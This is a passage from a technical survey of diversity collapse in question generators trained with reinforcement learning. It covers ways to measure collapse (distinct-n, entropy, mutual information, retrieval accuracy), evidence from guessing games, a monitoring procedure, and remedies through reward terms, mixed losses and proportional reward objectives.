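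The number of texts matters too, because each text is more likely to match another in a larger set. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that *Texygen* left its sample size unclear, and uses 1,000 sentences. Large samples take a lot of computation, since every text has to be compared with every other. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls the calculation intractable for large collections. The direction of the score can also vary, and *ReviewAgents* reports an inverted version in which higher means more diverse.

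Distinct-n tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words and phrases recur. Kirk and colleagues used a corrected version that divides by the number of different sequences expected from random draws. The correction matters when comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, which often changes output length.

Word counts can also miss a loss of variety in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. On story prompts, the length-corrected distinct-n score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a version trained to reason, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model's stories had become more similar even though their wording was more varied. Embeddings can miss repetition too, since questions on different subjects can need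 the same reasoning.

A generator that output random words would score very well on most of these measures, because none of them accounts for quality. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes that researchers rarely use diversity measures on their own.

### The entropy account

Entropy gives a more precise way to separate variety within a passage from dependence on the passage. Let Q be the question and P the passage, and let p(q) be how often the policy asks question q across all passages. Overall variety is

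> H(Q) = −Σ p(q) log₂ p(q)

Variety within a passage, H(Q|P), uses the same formula on one passage at a time and averages the results. The difference between them is the mutual information:

> I(Q;P) = H(Q) − H(Q|P)

It measures, in bits, how much a question reveals about which passage it came from. For the four generators, it gives these results.

| | H(Q) | H(Q\|P) | I(Q;P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 4.32 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
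| Near-copies, counted by wording | 4.32 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| Near-copies, grouped by meaning | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Stock list | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| One question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two bits are enough to pick out one passage from four. The stock list has as much variety within a passage, H(Q|P), as the varied questions, but its questions give no information about which passage they came from. A team that tracked only H(Q|P) could therefore miss this collapse. The near-copies show that entropy also depends on what counts as a different question.

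In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found the stock-list pattern in language models they trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks. The models' written reasoning stayed varied for any one prompt but depended less and less on what the prompt was. The researchers call this template collapse.

They estimated mutual information by checking how probable each text was under its own prompt and under the other prompts in the batch. For questions, the estimate would be

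> I(Q;P) ≈ average of log₂( probability given its own passage ÷ average probability over all passages in the batch )

The stock-list generator gives "what year did this happen?" a probability of 0.2 on every passage, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate is 0 bits. The varied generator gives "who conquered england?" a probability of 0.2 on the Hastings passage and 0 on the others. That question's average probability is 0.05, so the ratio is 4 and the estimate is 2 bits, which matches the table.

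A simpler version, retrieval accuracy, is the share of texts that are most probable under the prompt that produced them. With 64 prompts, a fully collapsed model would score about 1.6%, the same as guessing. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, retrieval accuracy fell before task performance did, while entropy within prompts stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure correlated with task success at 0.39, while the correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.14 and −0.11. The 0.39 correlation is modest, but the comparison suggests that entropy alone is a poor warning signal.

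Mutual information can miss drift toward generic questions because a name copied from the passage is enough to identify it. A generator that asks "what year was [name] founded?" about every passage would score well, and Xie and colleagues' "what year" questions probably would have too. Replacing names with a placeholder before scoring would help, as would using a batch of passages on similar subjects. Calculating the share of questions that use the most common openings measures this kind of drift directly.

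### Why averages miss the drift

An answerability reward is computed for each question separately, so averaging the rewards doesn't compare the questions with one another. If the QA model gave every question in the example a reward of 0.9, all four generators would have the same average.

Average BLEU against human questions has the same limitation. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* describes an extreme case in which a generator scores 100% by repeating one sentence from the reference collection. Repetition is less likely to score well in question generation, where each passage usually has its own reference, but a stock question still matches exactly whenever a human asked the same one. Grammar checks don't help either. *Texygen* found that a grammar-based measure tended to give higher scores to collapsed models, possibly because they had learned only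 a few sentence structures.

Having people rate questions one at a time also fails to reveal the drift, unless they judge how many other texts each question would fit, as Rao and Daumé III's raters did.

Accuracy measures can also miss a loss of diversity in other kinds of systems. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommendation system that began showing repetitive content while its accuracy measures remained good. The team took one to two weeks to confirm the problem, and did so only after deliberately checking diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from Pandey's data in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

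### Comparing a model with its own starting point

Karouzos and colleagues measured Olmo 3 after each training stage. The version trained to reason lost 62% of the base model's embedding diversity in supervised training and another 4% when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then restored 4%. Comparing only the base and final models would not have shown that the loss occurred before reinforcement learning.

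The decoding settings also have to be the same for every model compared. Karouzos and colleagues sampled from every version at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting was 1.0. A lower temperature concentrates sampling on probable words, so using each model's recommended setting would have mixed the effects of training and decoding.

Kirk and colleagues made this comparison for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people are likely to prefer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts and compared it with the supervised version of the same model. Summaries of the same post became much less diverse in wording and meaning, while diversity across summaries of different posts fell much less. A measure based on whether outputs contradict or imply each other showed no meaningful difference. They also used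 the same reward model to pick the best of 16 supervised outputs. This did not reduce diversity in wording or meaning across posts, so the loss there came from training on the reward rather than simply from preferring high-scoring summaries.

Some loss of variety is welcome because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. To separate this from other losses of variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, but on a programming test only 38% did. The equivalent for a question generator would be to measure diversity again among only the questions that people judge answerable.

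### Evidence from guessing games

Visual guessing games test whether reinforcement learning makes questions repetitive even when the reward isn't based on answerability. In GuessWhat?!, one player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a target object in a picture, and another player answers. The question generator earns a reward when the player asking the questions picks the right object.

*Beyond task success* (Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018) compared four systems that each asked eight questions per game. The first was a supervised baseline, and the second extended its design with reinforcement learning. The other two used a new design in which the question generator and the guesser shared an encoder, the part of the model that represents the picture and dialogue. One of these had only supervised training. The other added cooperative learning, in which it played games against itself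 to improve the guesser and encoder while its question generator kept training on human questions.

| | Baseline | Reinforcement learning | New design, supervised | New design, cooperative | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 40.7% | 56.3% | 49.7% | 58.4% | – |
| Games with a repeated question | 93.5% | 96.5% | 55.8% | 52.2% | – |
| Unique questions | 1.60% | 1.04% | 13.61% | 14.15% | 47.89% |
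| Vocabulary score | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.731 |
| Questions about location | 47.3% | 74.8% | 37.1% | 38.5% | 40.0% |

Shekhar and colleagues emphasize that the reinforcement learning system repeated a question in 96.5% of games, against 52.2% for the new design. Most of this difference comes from the design of the model, since the baseline, the closest thing to the reinforced system's starting point, already repeated a question in 93.5% of games.

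Reinforcement learning coincided with a rise in location questions from 47.3% to 74.8% and a drop of about a third in unique questions. In one game, the reinforced system asked "is it in top?" four times in a row, even though the first answer was yes. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that location questions are common because the guesser receives each object's coordinates. If so, the reward favored the questions its partner model could use most easily, much as SpanBERT's scores favored "what year".

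The vocabulary score, which compares the number of different words with the total, more than doubled after reinforcement learning, so a system can use a larger vocabulary while producing fewer unique questions. The reinforced system's random sampling may also have contributed to the increase, since the researchers found that greedy decoding and beam search gave it a smaller vocabulary.

*Visual Dialogue State Tracking for Question Generation* (Pang and Wang, 2019) describes a system that tracks which objects still deserve attention and was trained with reinforcement learning on a reward for winning. It repeated a question in only 21.9% of games and won about 67% of games on new pictures, so a reward for winning doesn't have to produce constant repetition. The paper gives no repetition rate for the supervised model, so the result can't show whether reinforcement learning made repetition more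 or less common.

*The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (Testoni and Bernardi, 2021) gives a cleaner comparison from GuessWhich, a game in which the questioner has to identify a picture it can't see. After reinforcement learning, the share of games with a repeated question fell from 93.0% to 81.2%, and the overlap between questions in a game also fell. Task success hardly changed. However, training also included a term that discouraged similar consecutive questions, so the reward may not have caused the drop in repetition.

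Testoni and Bernardi combined five measures of repetition and vocabulary into one score for how much each system's dialogues differed from human ones. Across three games, the score's correlation with task success was below 0.15. During supervised training, the dialogues kept becoming more humanlike after task success had stopped improving, so choosing the version with the highest task success meant stopping while the language was still getting better.

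Success correlates weakly with question quality, possibly because the systems could win many games with common words alone. Better questions can still help. A GuessWhat?! guesser's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 60.6% when it received human dialogues instead of its own system's.

These games probably make the problem look worse than it is in reading comprehension. "Is it a person?" is a sensible first question for almost any picture, and the systems had to ask eight questions even when they already had enough information, while human players could stop early. Repetition rates also varied between measurements, so differences of a few points between training methods are weak evidence. Testoni and Bernardi found repeated questions in 65.0% of the supervised system's games and 36.8% of the cooperative system's, while Shekhar and colleagues found them in 55.8% and 52.2%, respectively.

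### A monitoring procedure

Monitoring should start with the supervised model, before any reinforcement learning, and use the same passages and settings throughout. The passages should be held out from training and include groups of passages on similar subjects. Kirk and colleagues' sample of 500 inputs with 16 outputs each is a reasonable size. Sampling at a temperature of 1 measures the policy itself. A separate set of questions should be generated with the decoding method used for users, such as beam search, to measure the combined effect of the policy and the search.

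At each checkpoint, the team would log:

- the average reward and how much rewards vary within a passage
- the number of different meanings among each passage's 16 questions, found by grouping similar embeddings
- the number of unique questions and the share of the five most common openings, using one question per passage
- retrieval accuracy, with names intact and with names replaced by placeholders
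- perplexity under a language model that plays no part in the reward

The spread of rewards is worth logging because Wang and colleagues found that training on prompts whose rewards varied little lowered both performance and mutual information. Measuring the supervised model several times with different random samples would show how much each number varies by chance.

| Failure | Pattern while reward rises or holds steady |
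|---|---|
| Generic collapse | Unique questions and retrieval accuracy fall. Variety within a passage may not change. |
| Candidate narrowing | The number of meanings within a passage falls. Retrieval accuracy stays high. |
| Unreadable questions | Perplexity rises or human ratings of fluency fall. Diversity measures may look normal or even improve. |

If a growing share of questions begin with common openings while retrieval accuracy is high, this suggests that the generator is settling on a template but still filling in names. In that case, replacing the names with placeholders would lower retrieval accuracy.

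Someone also has to read the questions, because perplexity can improve while human ratings of fluency fall, as happened in Hosking and Riedel's experiment. The reader should compare about 50 questions from different passages side by side and try to guess what each passage was about before seeing it.

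## Remedies that change the reward

When a generator drifts, the most direct remedy is to add something to its reward that a generic question scores badly on. The usual form is

> reward = answerability + weight × another score

though some researchers replace answerability altogether. They have tried scores for new information, specificity, variety, difficulty and usefulness to a learner. Each score gives the policy a better target, but a policy can also satisfy each one cheaply.

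### New information and specificity

In *Stay Hungry, Stay Focused*, Qi, Zhang and Manning trained a small recurrent generator to play the student in QuAC, the dataset that gave Scialom and Staiano's generator its stock question. The generator reads the topic and the conversation so far, but not the section that contains the answers. A QA model answers each generated question from that hidden section, and the first score measures how much of the answer is new:

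> informativeness = 1 − largest share of the answer's words found in any one earlier answer

The score is 0.2 if one earlier answer already contained eight of the answer's ten words, and zero if the QA model finds no answer.

This score rewards both "What else?" and unanswerable questions that the QA model answers anyway. In a conversation about the singer Alison Moyet's work in the 1990s, the generator asked about her first recording, which the section was unlikely to cover, and still earned a high score.

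The second score, specificity, is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the question is the one a person asked next. The classifier's negative examples were questions that occurred more than once in the training data and other questions from the same conversation. The first group teaches it to give low scores to stock questions, and the second teaches it to give low scores to questions that don't follow from what the speakers have just discussed.

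The reward was the plain average of the two scores. The researchers weighted the reinforcement learning loss at 0.98 and the supervised loss at 0.02, after tuning on held-out conversations.

| Questions from | Informativeness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.664 | 0.779 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Humans | 0.635 | 0.821 |

Two PhD students then ranked the questions for 200 turns without knowing their source. They found the trained model's question more informative than the supervised model's in 19.25% of comparisons and less informative in 6.25%. They found it more specific in 25.5% and less specific in 18%. The rest were ties, partly because the two models often wrote the same question.

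The raters judged the trained model's question less specific than the human one in 55.75% of cases and more specific in 15.25%, although the classifier had scored the model's questions slightly higher. Qi and colleagues attribute the model's lower overall ratings largely to questions that were still too generic, along with lapses of common sense such as "What did he do after his death?"

Averaging also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other. If "What else?" scores 1.0 for informativeness and 0.2 for specificity, its reward is 0.60. A question that scores 0.5 for informativeness and 0.6 for specificity is probably better, but its reward is only 0.55.

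The trained generator did repeat fewer long phrases from earlier in the conversation. It repeated sequences of eight or more words less than people did, since people often fell back on "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" However, the researchers used greedy decoding, and in Scialom and Staiano's printed examples that question appeared only with wider beams. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a specificity reward would prevent the question under beam search.

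### Penalties on repeated questions

Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, studied a game in which a questioner reads a one-line description of a hidden picture, asks ten questions and tries to identify the picture. The questioner was rewarded for how much its guess improved after each answer. They traced its repeated questions to its internal state, a vector summarizing the dialogue, which hardly changed between rounds.

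Their first remedy penalized cosine similarity between successive states. The network learned to flip the direction of the vector every round, and it repeated its questions in alternating rounds. Their second version compares the vectors' lengths instead:

> Δ = | length of the previous state − length of the current state |
>
> bonus = 0.5Δ² if Δ is below 0.1, otherwise 0.1 × (Δ − 0.05)

Training maximizes this bonus, so the questioner gains by changing its state. The table shows the average number of different questions in a ten-question dialogue.

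| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 6.57 | 7.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.70 | 8.19 |

The bonus added about 1.5 different questions per dialogue to the earlier reinforcement learning model. Comparing these four models separates the effect of the reward from that of a term discouraging repetition, which was not possible with Testoni and Bernardi's results on a similar game. Reinforcement learning alone added 0.13 different questions, the bonus alone added 0.88, and the two together added 1.62.

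Human raters also found the resulting dialogues more consistent, fluent and detailed. Relevance fell slightly, since the model now gave somewhat lower probability to the questions people had asked.

Because the bonus compares only neighboring rounds, a questioner could earn it by alternating between two questions. Murahari and colleagues found the same question two rounds apart in about 15% of question pairs, against about 22% for the supervised model, so this kind of repetition did not become more common. They suspect that alternating is too specific a strategy for a model to discover easily, but their earlier cosine version of the bonus had produced this pattern. A more likely explanation is that the model could easily satisfy the cosine version by flipping a vector and had no equally easy shortcut for this bonus.

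### Borrowed templates

Gou and colleagues tried to vary the phrasing of questions about a fixed answer. Their system first writes an ordinary question and blanks out its content words to get a template. A retriever then looks for other templates in a bank made from the training questions, and a second generator writes a new question in the style of each. For a passage quoting the economist J. A. Hobson, the template "Who would be seen as having been ___ in the ___?" led to "Who would be seen as having been best in the development of the earth?"

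Reinforcement learning trained the retriever and the second generator together, with the reward

> reward = consistency + λ × (words shared by question and template ÷ all different words in the two)

Consistency is the averaged probability of the target answer, as described earlier. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.25 cut Pairwise-BLEU, the overlap among the five questions for one passage, from 74.7 to 35.2 and lowered the QA model's F1 score from 85.2 to 78.2. The questions became much more varied, with a moderate loss of consistency.

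The researchers also changed parts of the system one at a time. The middle columns of this table show how much the system's top question and the best of its five questions overlap with the human question.

| Version | Top question | Best of five | Pairwise-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19.25 | 23.23 | 48.91 |
| Retriever not trained with the generator | 19.94 | 23.40 | 51.70 |
| Templates not grouped during training | 15.58 | 23.04 | 61.06 |
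| Search with the whole question instead of its template | 19.00 | 23.59 | 54.09 |

Grouping increased variety the most. During training, the full system sorts the retrieved templates into groups with similar wording and picks one at random from each. Without this step, Gou and colleagues warn, the retriever can put all its probability on a few templates very close to the original. The second part of the reward can't prevent this because it measures how closely each question follows its template, without comparing questions with each other. Training the retriever jointly increased variety much less and made the questions match human ones slightly less closely.

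This part of the reward can also favor generic questions, because every name that ties a question to its passage lowers the score. Suppose the template for the Hastings passage is "in what ___ was ___?" The question "in what year was the battle of hastings fought?" has nine different words and shares three with the template, so it scores 0.33. "In what year was this?" shares three of five and scores 0.60. The QA model answers 1066 to both, so with λ at 0.25 the generic question earns 0.07 more reward.

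Three annotators checked the questions for 50 passages. On average, 3.36 of the system's five questions were answerable from the passage, and 2.36 were both answerable and different from one another. The same kind of language model without templates, sampling from its more probable words, averaged 3.00 and 1.78. The templates helped, but more than half of the system's questions were still unanswerable or redundant.

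### Harder questions

A reward for difficulty should discourage easy generic questions such as "what year did this happen?" Thorne and colleagues based their reward on the mistakes of three QA models, scoring about 8,000 SQuAD questions by how many of the models got each one wrong. They then trained a reward model to pick the harder question from every pair about the same passage that had different scores.

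The reward model chose correctly in 70.7% of test pairs with the passage as input and 63.7% without it. The researchers then trained their Llama-2 generator on its scores with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They gave a negative reward to output in the wrong format.

The accuracy of three QA models on the new questions fell from 65.4% to 60.1%, from 65.3% to 60.6% and from 61.6% to 58.2%. These figures cover only questions that two language-model judges had accepted as answerable. The share of output that passed all the checks rose from 49% to 54%. These results and the human ratings, which showed no loss of answerability, are decent evidence that the questions became somewhat harder without becoming worse.

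The evidence on diversity is thin. Thorne and colleagues calculated Self-BLEU among questions about the same passage. Human questions varied the most and the untrained Llama-2's questions varied the least, but the untrained model rarely wrote two valid questions for one passage, and when it did, they were often identical. Thorne and colleagues don't single out any effect of reinforcement learning. Even a clear result would have concerned only candidate narrowing, because the measure doesn't compare questions about different passages. *Ask-E* adds a separate bonus for questions with varied embeddings rather than relying on difficulty to produce variety.

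A question generator can easily make a question hard by making it confused. For example, one passage described the explorer Zheng He as representing the Ming dynasty, and a model asked "What did the Ming dynasty represent?" The reward model learned only which questions QA models get wrong, while the answerability checks apply to the finished questions.

### Usefulness to a learner

Answerability and difficulty both measure how well a QA model answers a question. Recent work instead measures whether a learner would gain anything from the question.

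Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, used GPT-4o-mini in three roles. One copy writes questions about a textbook chapter, and another answers them from general knowledge. A third plays a student who reads only the question-answer pairs and then takes the end-of-chapter exam. Each pair gets a score for its contribution:

> utility = 0.5 × (exam score with only this pair − score with none) + 0.5 × (score with all pairs − score with all but this one)

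The second half of the utility measure penalizes near-copies. Suppose a pair raises the exam score by 0.15 alone, and removing it from the set lowers the score by 0.15. Its utility is the average of the two, 0.15. If the set also contains a near-copy, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so the utility of each drops to 0.075. The researchers kept questions with a utility of at least 0.1, so they would discard both.

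The setup probably also discourages some generic questions. The answering model doesn't see the chapter, so it can't give a useful answer to "what year did this happen?"

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on the questions they kept, a simpler procedure than reinforcement learning. The simulated student's average exam score was 55.1, against 46.5 with the best prompting method and 23.9 with no study material. When they instead selected questions for relevance to the text, or for expected information gain (how much an answer reduces uncertainty), the selected measure rose but exam scores did not improve.

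Utility correlated at 0.32 with human readers' ratings of how useful the questions were, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in those ratings. The formula also does not penalize long answers. "What are the 'Twelve Principles of Green Chemistry'?" had high utility but was rated low in relevance. A policy optimized more strongly might learn to ask for long lists or overviews in every chapter, since a long answer is likely to cover something on the exam.

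In *KT4EQG*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the choice of topic away from the generator. A separate model estimates from a student's past answers which concepts the student has mastered, then selects the concept that would help most. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator, Qwen3-8B, for writing a question that matches that concept. The scorer that judges the match learned to distinguish a question's own concept from other concepts, so a question that fits all of them equally well has no advantage. Rao and Daumé III's scorer, which compared products, also gave such questions no advantage.

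In simulated practice sessions, the trained generator's most common concept accounted for 5.2% of its questions. The untrained Qwen3-8B's most common concept accounted for 35.3%, with concepts chosen in the same way. When the concept was a classic puzzle about counting two kinds of animals, the trained generator produced a question about how many of 23 vehicles were cars if they had 54 wheels in total. The untrained model's question was how many of 24 apples were green if 10 were red, which takes one subtraction.

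The comparison includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much the reward contributed. The scorer that supplied the reward also classified the questions for this count, which may inflate the trained generator's result. The simulated exams have a similar weakness, because the model that chose the concepts also predicted the exam results. With two other models of student knowledge, the advantage varied between subjects.

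The learner can also be another language model. In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write questions that would help a small student model learn from a stronger teacher. The student answers a question, and the teacher predicts each next word of that answer. The reward, which doesn't require a known correct answer, is high where the two models disagree but the teacher still favors words that the student rated as plausible.

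This signal adds up over the student's answer, so a question can score well because it leads to a long answer. The researchers therefore divide the total by the answer's length raised to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, an answer four times as long still doubles the reward if the average signal per word stays the same. They also warn that a generator trained on the signal alone can end up producing repetitive questions. Their full reward includes a length penalty and a diversity factor, and removing either one lowered the student's accuracy on all three competition mathematics tests they used.

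A student model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 46.2% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained on questions from a generator that had been trained with the full reward. The student averaged 41.1% when trained on an untrained generator's questions and 43.0% when trained on an existing question bank.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) similarly describes learning gain as the right objective for tutoring models but insufficient by itself. It warns that training against one fixed simulated student risks overfitting to that student's mistakes. A reward based on learning replaces the QA model with a simulated student, and the generator can exploit that student's quirks just as it could exploit SpanBERT's preference for "what year" questions.

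### The limits of adding terms

Each term added to the reward relies on another scorer that makes mistakes. Qi and colleagues' specificity classifier reached an F1 of about 75% on held-out questions, and Thorne and colleagues' reward model misjudged almost three pairs in ten. A second scorer helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. When Xie and colleagues added fluency and relevance rewards to the answerability reward, they recovered only a third of the loss in human-rated answerability.

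Someone also has to choose the weights, and a weight that suits one reward may be useless with another. Under Xie and colleagues' logarithmic formula, raising the QA model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to the reward. If a specificity score between 0 and 1 has a weight of 1, a question that went from perfectly specific to perfectly generic would lose only 1, so its total reward would still rise.

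Multiplying scores makes it harder for a high score to compensate for a low one. The "What else?" question with scores of 1.0 and 0.2 would get 0.20, and its competitor with 0.5 and 0.6 would get 0.30, which reverses their order. Sun and colleagues also multiply their main signal by length and diversity factors, so that the discount is proportional whatever the signal's scale. The drawback of multiplying is that a good question gets a total of zero if one scorer mistakenly gives it a zero.

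A reward term that compares only the questions for one passage gives full marks to a varied list of stock questions, even if the generator reuses that list for every passage. Diversity measures computed within a passage have the same limitation, and no choice of weights can fix it. Murahari and colleagues' bonus has this limitation because it is computed over one dialogue at a time, and so does the part of Lee and colleagues' utility score that discourages near-copies within a chapter.

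Qi and colleagues' classifier uses information from other conversations, but its examples of frequent questions come from people. If the policy starts repeating a phrase that people seldom used, the classifier has no examples of that phrase as a stock question. Detecting the repetition requires counting the policy's own questions across many passages. Sun and colleagues do this within each training batch, and the diversity reward in *OpenSIR* (2025) is also meant to encourage variety within a batch. Another option is to keep a running record of past questions, as *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) does.

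## Remedies that change the training objective or the decoding

Some remedies keep the reward unchanged. They change how training uses the scores, so that a question with a slightly higher reward no longer dominates the output, or they retrain part of the generator afterward. Others change only how a team picks questions from a finished model.

### Why the usual anchors only slow the drift

Most systems already have an anchor, either a supervised loss mixed into the second training stage or a KL penalty. Neither changes the rewards, so the same question still scores highest. The anchor only limits how much probability that question gains.

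The best policy under a mixed loss has a simple formula, much like the one for the KL penalty. Let h(y) be how often people ask question y about a passage, and let γ be the weight on the reward. Training maximizes

> γ × Σ π(y) r(y) + (1 − γ) × Σ h(y) log π(y)

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one question to another gains nothing, so γ r(y) + (1 − γ) h(y) / π(y) has the same value c for every question that people ask. Rearranging gives

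> π(y) = (1 − γ) h(y) / (c − γ r(y))

The table applies this to the four invented questions from the earlier examples, with the supervised model's probabilities as the human shares.

| Question | Reward | Human share | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.9 | 5% | 5% | 7% | 93% |
| Specific A | 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Specific B | 0.7 | 25% | 26% | 27% | 3% |
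| Specific C | 0.5 | 40% | 39% | 36% | 2% |

Zhu and Hauff's weights correspond to γ = 0.2, and Qi and colleagues' to 0.98. The comparison is rough, because the reward's scale also affects the outcome and Qi and colleagues' reward already included a score for specificity. But it shows why one mixed loss can leave a generator almost unchanged while another hardly restrains it.

The supervised term helps preserve only questions that people asked. Up to a constant, it is a forward KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to any question in the human data. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes the same kind of penalty but uses the starting model's outputs instead of human text, so it also helps preserve good outputs that no person wrote.

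Honda and colleagues tested a mixed loss in image captioning. They measured how specific the captions were by how often a separate model, given a caption, ranked the right image first among the 5,000 test images. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, the mixed loss increased the number of different words their Transformer model used from 753 to 1,083, but raised this rate only from 26.6% to 27.3%, so the extra words made the captions barely more specific. With an older captioning model, the mixed loss raised the rate from 16.3% to 19.1%, but supervised training alone reached 19.0%, so the supervised part of the loss had mostly canceled the effect of reinforcement learning.

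### Making probability proportional to reward

A more ambitious remedy replaces the goal of a high average reward. Ren, Wang and Rafferty (2025), in *Enhancing Question Generation through Diversity-Seeking Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Policy Decomposition*, trained an answer-aware generator to ask each question with a probability proportional to its reward:

> π(y) = r(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible questions

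This objective should make two questions with rewards of 0.90 and 0.89 almost equally common, whereas the best policy under the usual objective always generates the first.

No computer can calculate Z directly, so a second network learns to estimate it for each passage and answer. Training then minimizes the squared gap between the two sides of the formula on a log scale:

> loss = [ log π(y) + log Z − log r(y) ]²

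If the loss is zero for every question, each question's probability equals its share of the total reward. Until then, each update raises a question's probability if it is below that share and lowers it if it is above. The update lowers even the highest-reward question's probability when it is too high, whereas REINFORCE would keep raising it.

The formula has to hold for every question, whichever model generated it. Ren and colleagues could therefore train on questions from the current policy, from the same policy sampled at a different temperature, and from a store of earlier high-scoring questions. This eases the problem that a policy can only reinforce the questions it currently generates.

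Sinha and colleagues aim at the same target by dividing each reward by the probability of the output that earned it. In the average update, this cancels the multiplier that favors common outputs, which leaves

> Σ r(y) ∇log π(y)

Dividing each question's reward by its probability under the policy gives the update for supervised training on a dataset where each question occurs in proportion to its reward. Training then no longer needs a KL penalty to prevent collapse, and the penalty's strength only sets how close the policy stays to the starting model. However, the updates are noisy, because a question with a probability of 0.001 has its reward multiplied by 1,000 when it is sampled.

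Proportional training prevents one question from getting all the probability, but it doesn't favor specific questions. The four rewards in the example add up to 2.7, so the generic question should get 0.9 / 2.7, or 33%, up from 5% in the supervised model. The KL formula gave it a smaller share at β = 1 and a larger one at β = 0.1.

A larger difficulty is that weak questions vastly outnumber good ones. Ren and colleagues' fluency score is the geometric mean of a question's word probabilities. A ten-word question with a mean of 0.5 scores five times as high as one with a mean of 0.1. But at most about 1,000 ten-word questions can have a mean of 0.5, while up to 10 billion can have a mean of 0.1. A policy whose probabilities matched these rewards perfectly could therefore spend most of its probability on poor questions. In practice, training starts from a supervised model and stops long before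 that point.

### The summary step

Ren and colleagues also split the task in two. The generator first writes a one-sentence summary of the fact that contains the answer, then turns it into a question. For a passage on Nikola Tesla's death with the answer "86", it might write "Tesla died at the age of 86 in 1943" and then "How old was Tesla when he died in 1943?" To get summaries for supervised training, the researchers used a model that converts each human question and its answer into a statement.

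Each step has its own reward. The summary's reward is the probability, estimated by a separate model, that the passage implies the summary. The question's reward is its fluency score multiplied by the averaged probability of the target answer, the same form of answerability reward that Gou and colleagues used. The loss uses the product of the two rewards and the joint probability of the summary and question.

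By writing the summary first, the generator produces the content of a question before its wording. This step made training more efficient, since sampled questions reached high rewards sooner. It also made the supervised model's questions closer to the human ones, though slightly less varied.

### How much variety the new objective kept

All the trained models started from T5-large, a language model from 2019. The experiment used two train-test splits of SQuAD, along with NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. Ren and colleagues generated five questions for each pair of passage and answer, then measured how much the five overlapped. The REINFORCE and PPO versions also used the summary step, so the comparison isolates the training method fairly well. The last row covers LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, two chat models that received only a prompt.

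| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | SQuAD, first split | SQuAD, second split | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step supervised model | 49.85 | 52.88 | 39.74 |
| After REINFORCE | 67.79 | 71.71 | 63.63 |
| After PPO | 56.85 | 61.91 | 55.44 |
| After the new objective | 55.28 | 58.63 | 49.19 |
| Prompted chat models | 69.88–75.14 | 69.92–77.87 | 68.83–74.36 |

The new objective avoided about 70% of the increase that REINFORCE caused on the first SQuAD split and about 60% on NewsQA. On all three test sets, the generator was still less varied than the supervised model it started from. On the first SQuAD split, the new objective beat PPO by less than two points, so PPO, an ordinary algorithm that limits the size of each update, achieved most of the improvement over REINFORCE there.

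The prompted chat models produced more repetitive questions than the trained generators, except that one version of Mistral-7B was slightly more varied than the REINFORCE generator on the second split. Replacing a small reinforced generator with a prompted chat model of the same generation as those tested could therefore make the questions more repetitive.

GPT-3.5 judged whether each question was answerable and then tried to answer it.

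| Judged answerable | SQuAD, first split | SQuAD, second split | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After REINFORCE | 90.12% | 94.34% | 91.34% |
| After PPO | 84.04% | 93.89% | 90.30% |
| After the new objective | 86.39% | 94.99% | 91.55% |

On the first split, GPT-3.5 also answered 82.66% of REINFORCE's answerable questions correctly, compared with 80.93% for the new objective. Multiplying these accuracies by the share of questions that were answerable gives about 74 usable questions per 100 for REINFORCE and 70 for the new objective. On NewsQA, both methods produced about 59 per 100.

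The extra successes on SQuAD may have little value. In a human evaluation, Ren and colleagues found that REINFORCE's questions were highly extractive, staying close to the passage's wording. They suggest that this made the questions easy for GPT-3.5 and that the policy was over-optimized. Yuan and colleagues' generator had also drifted toward the passage's wording.

The remaining loss of variety came more from the summary reward than from the question reward. When each was used alone on the first split, the question reward raised Self-BLEU from 49.85 to 51.18, and the summary reward raised it to 53.40. The summary reward may have narrowed the output more because copying the passage is the surest way to write a summary that the passage implies.

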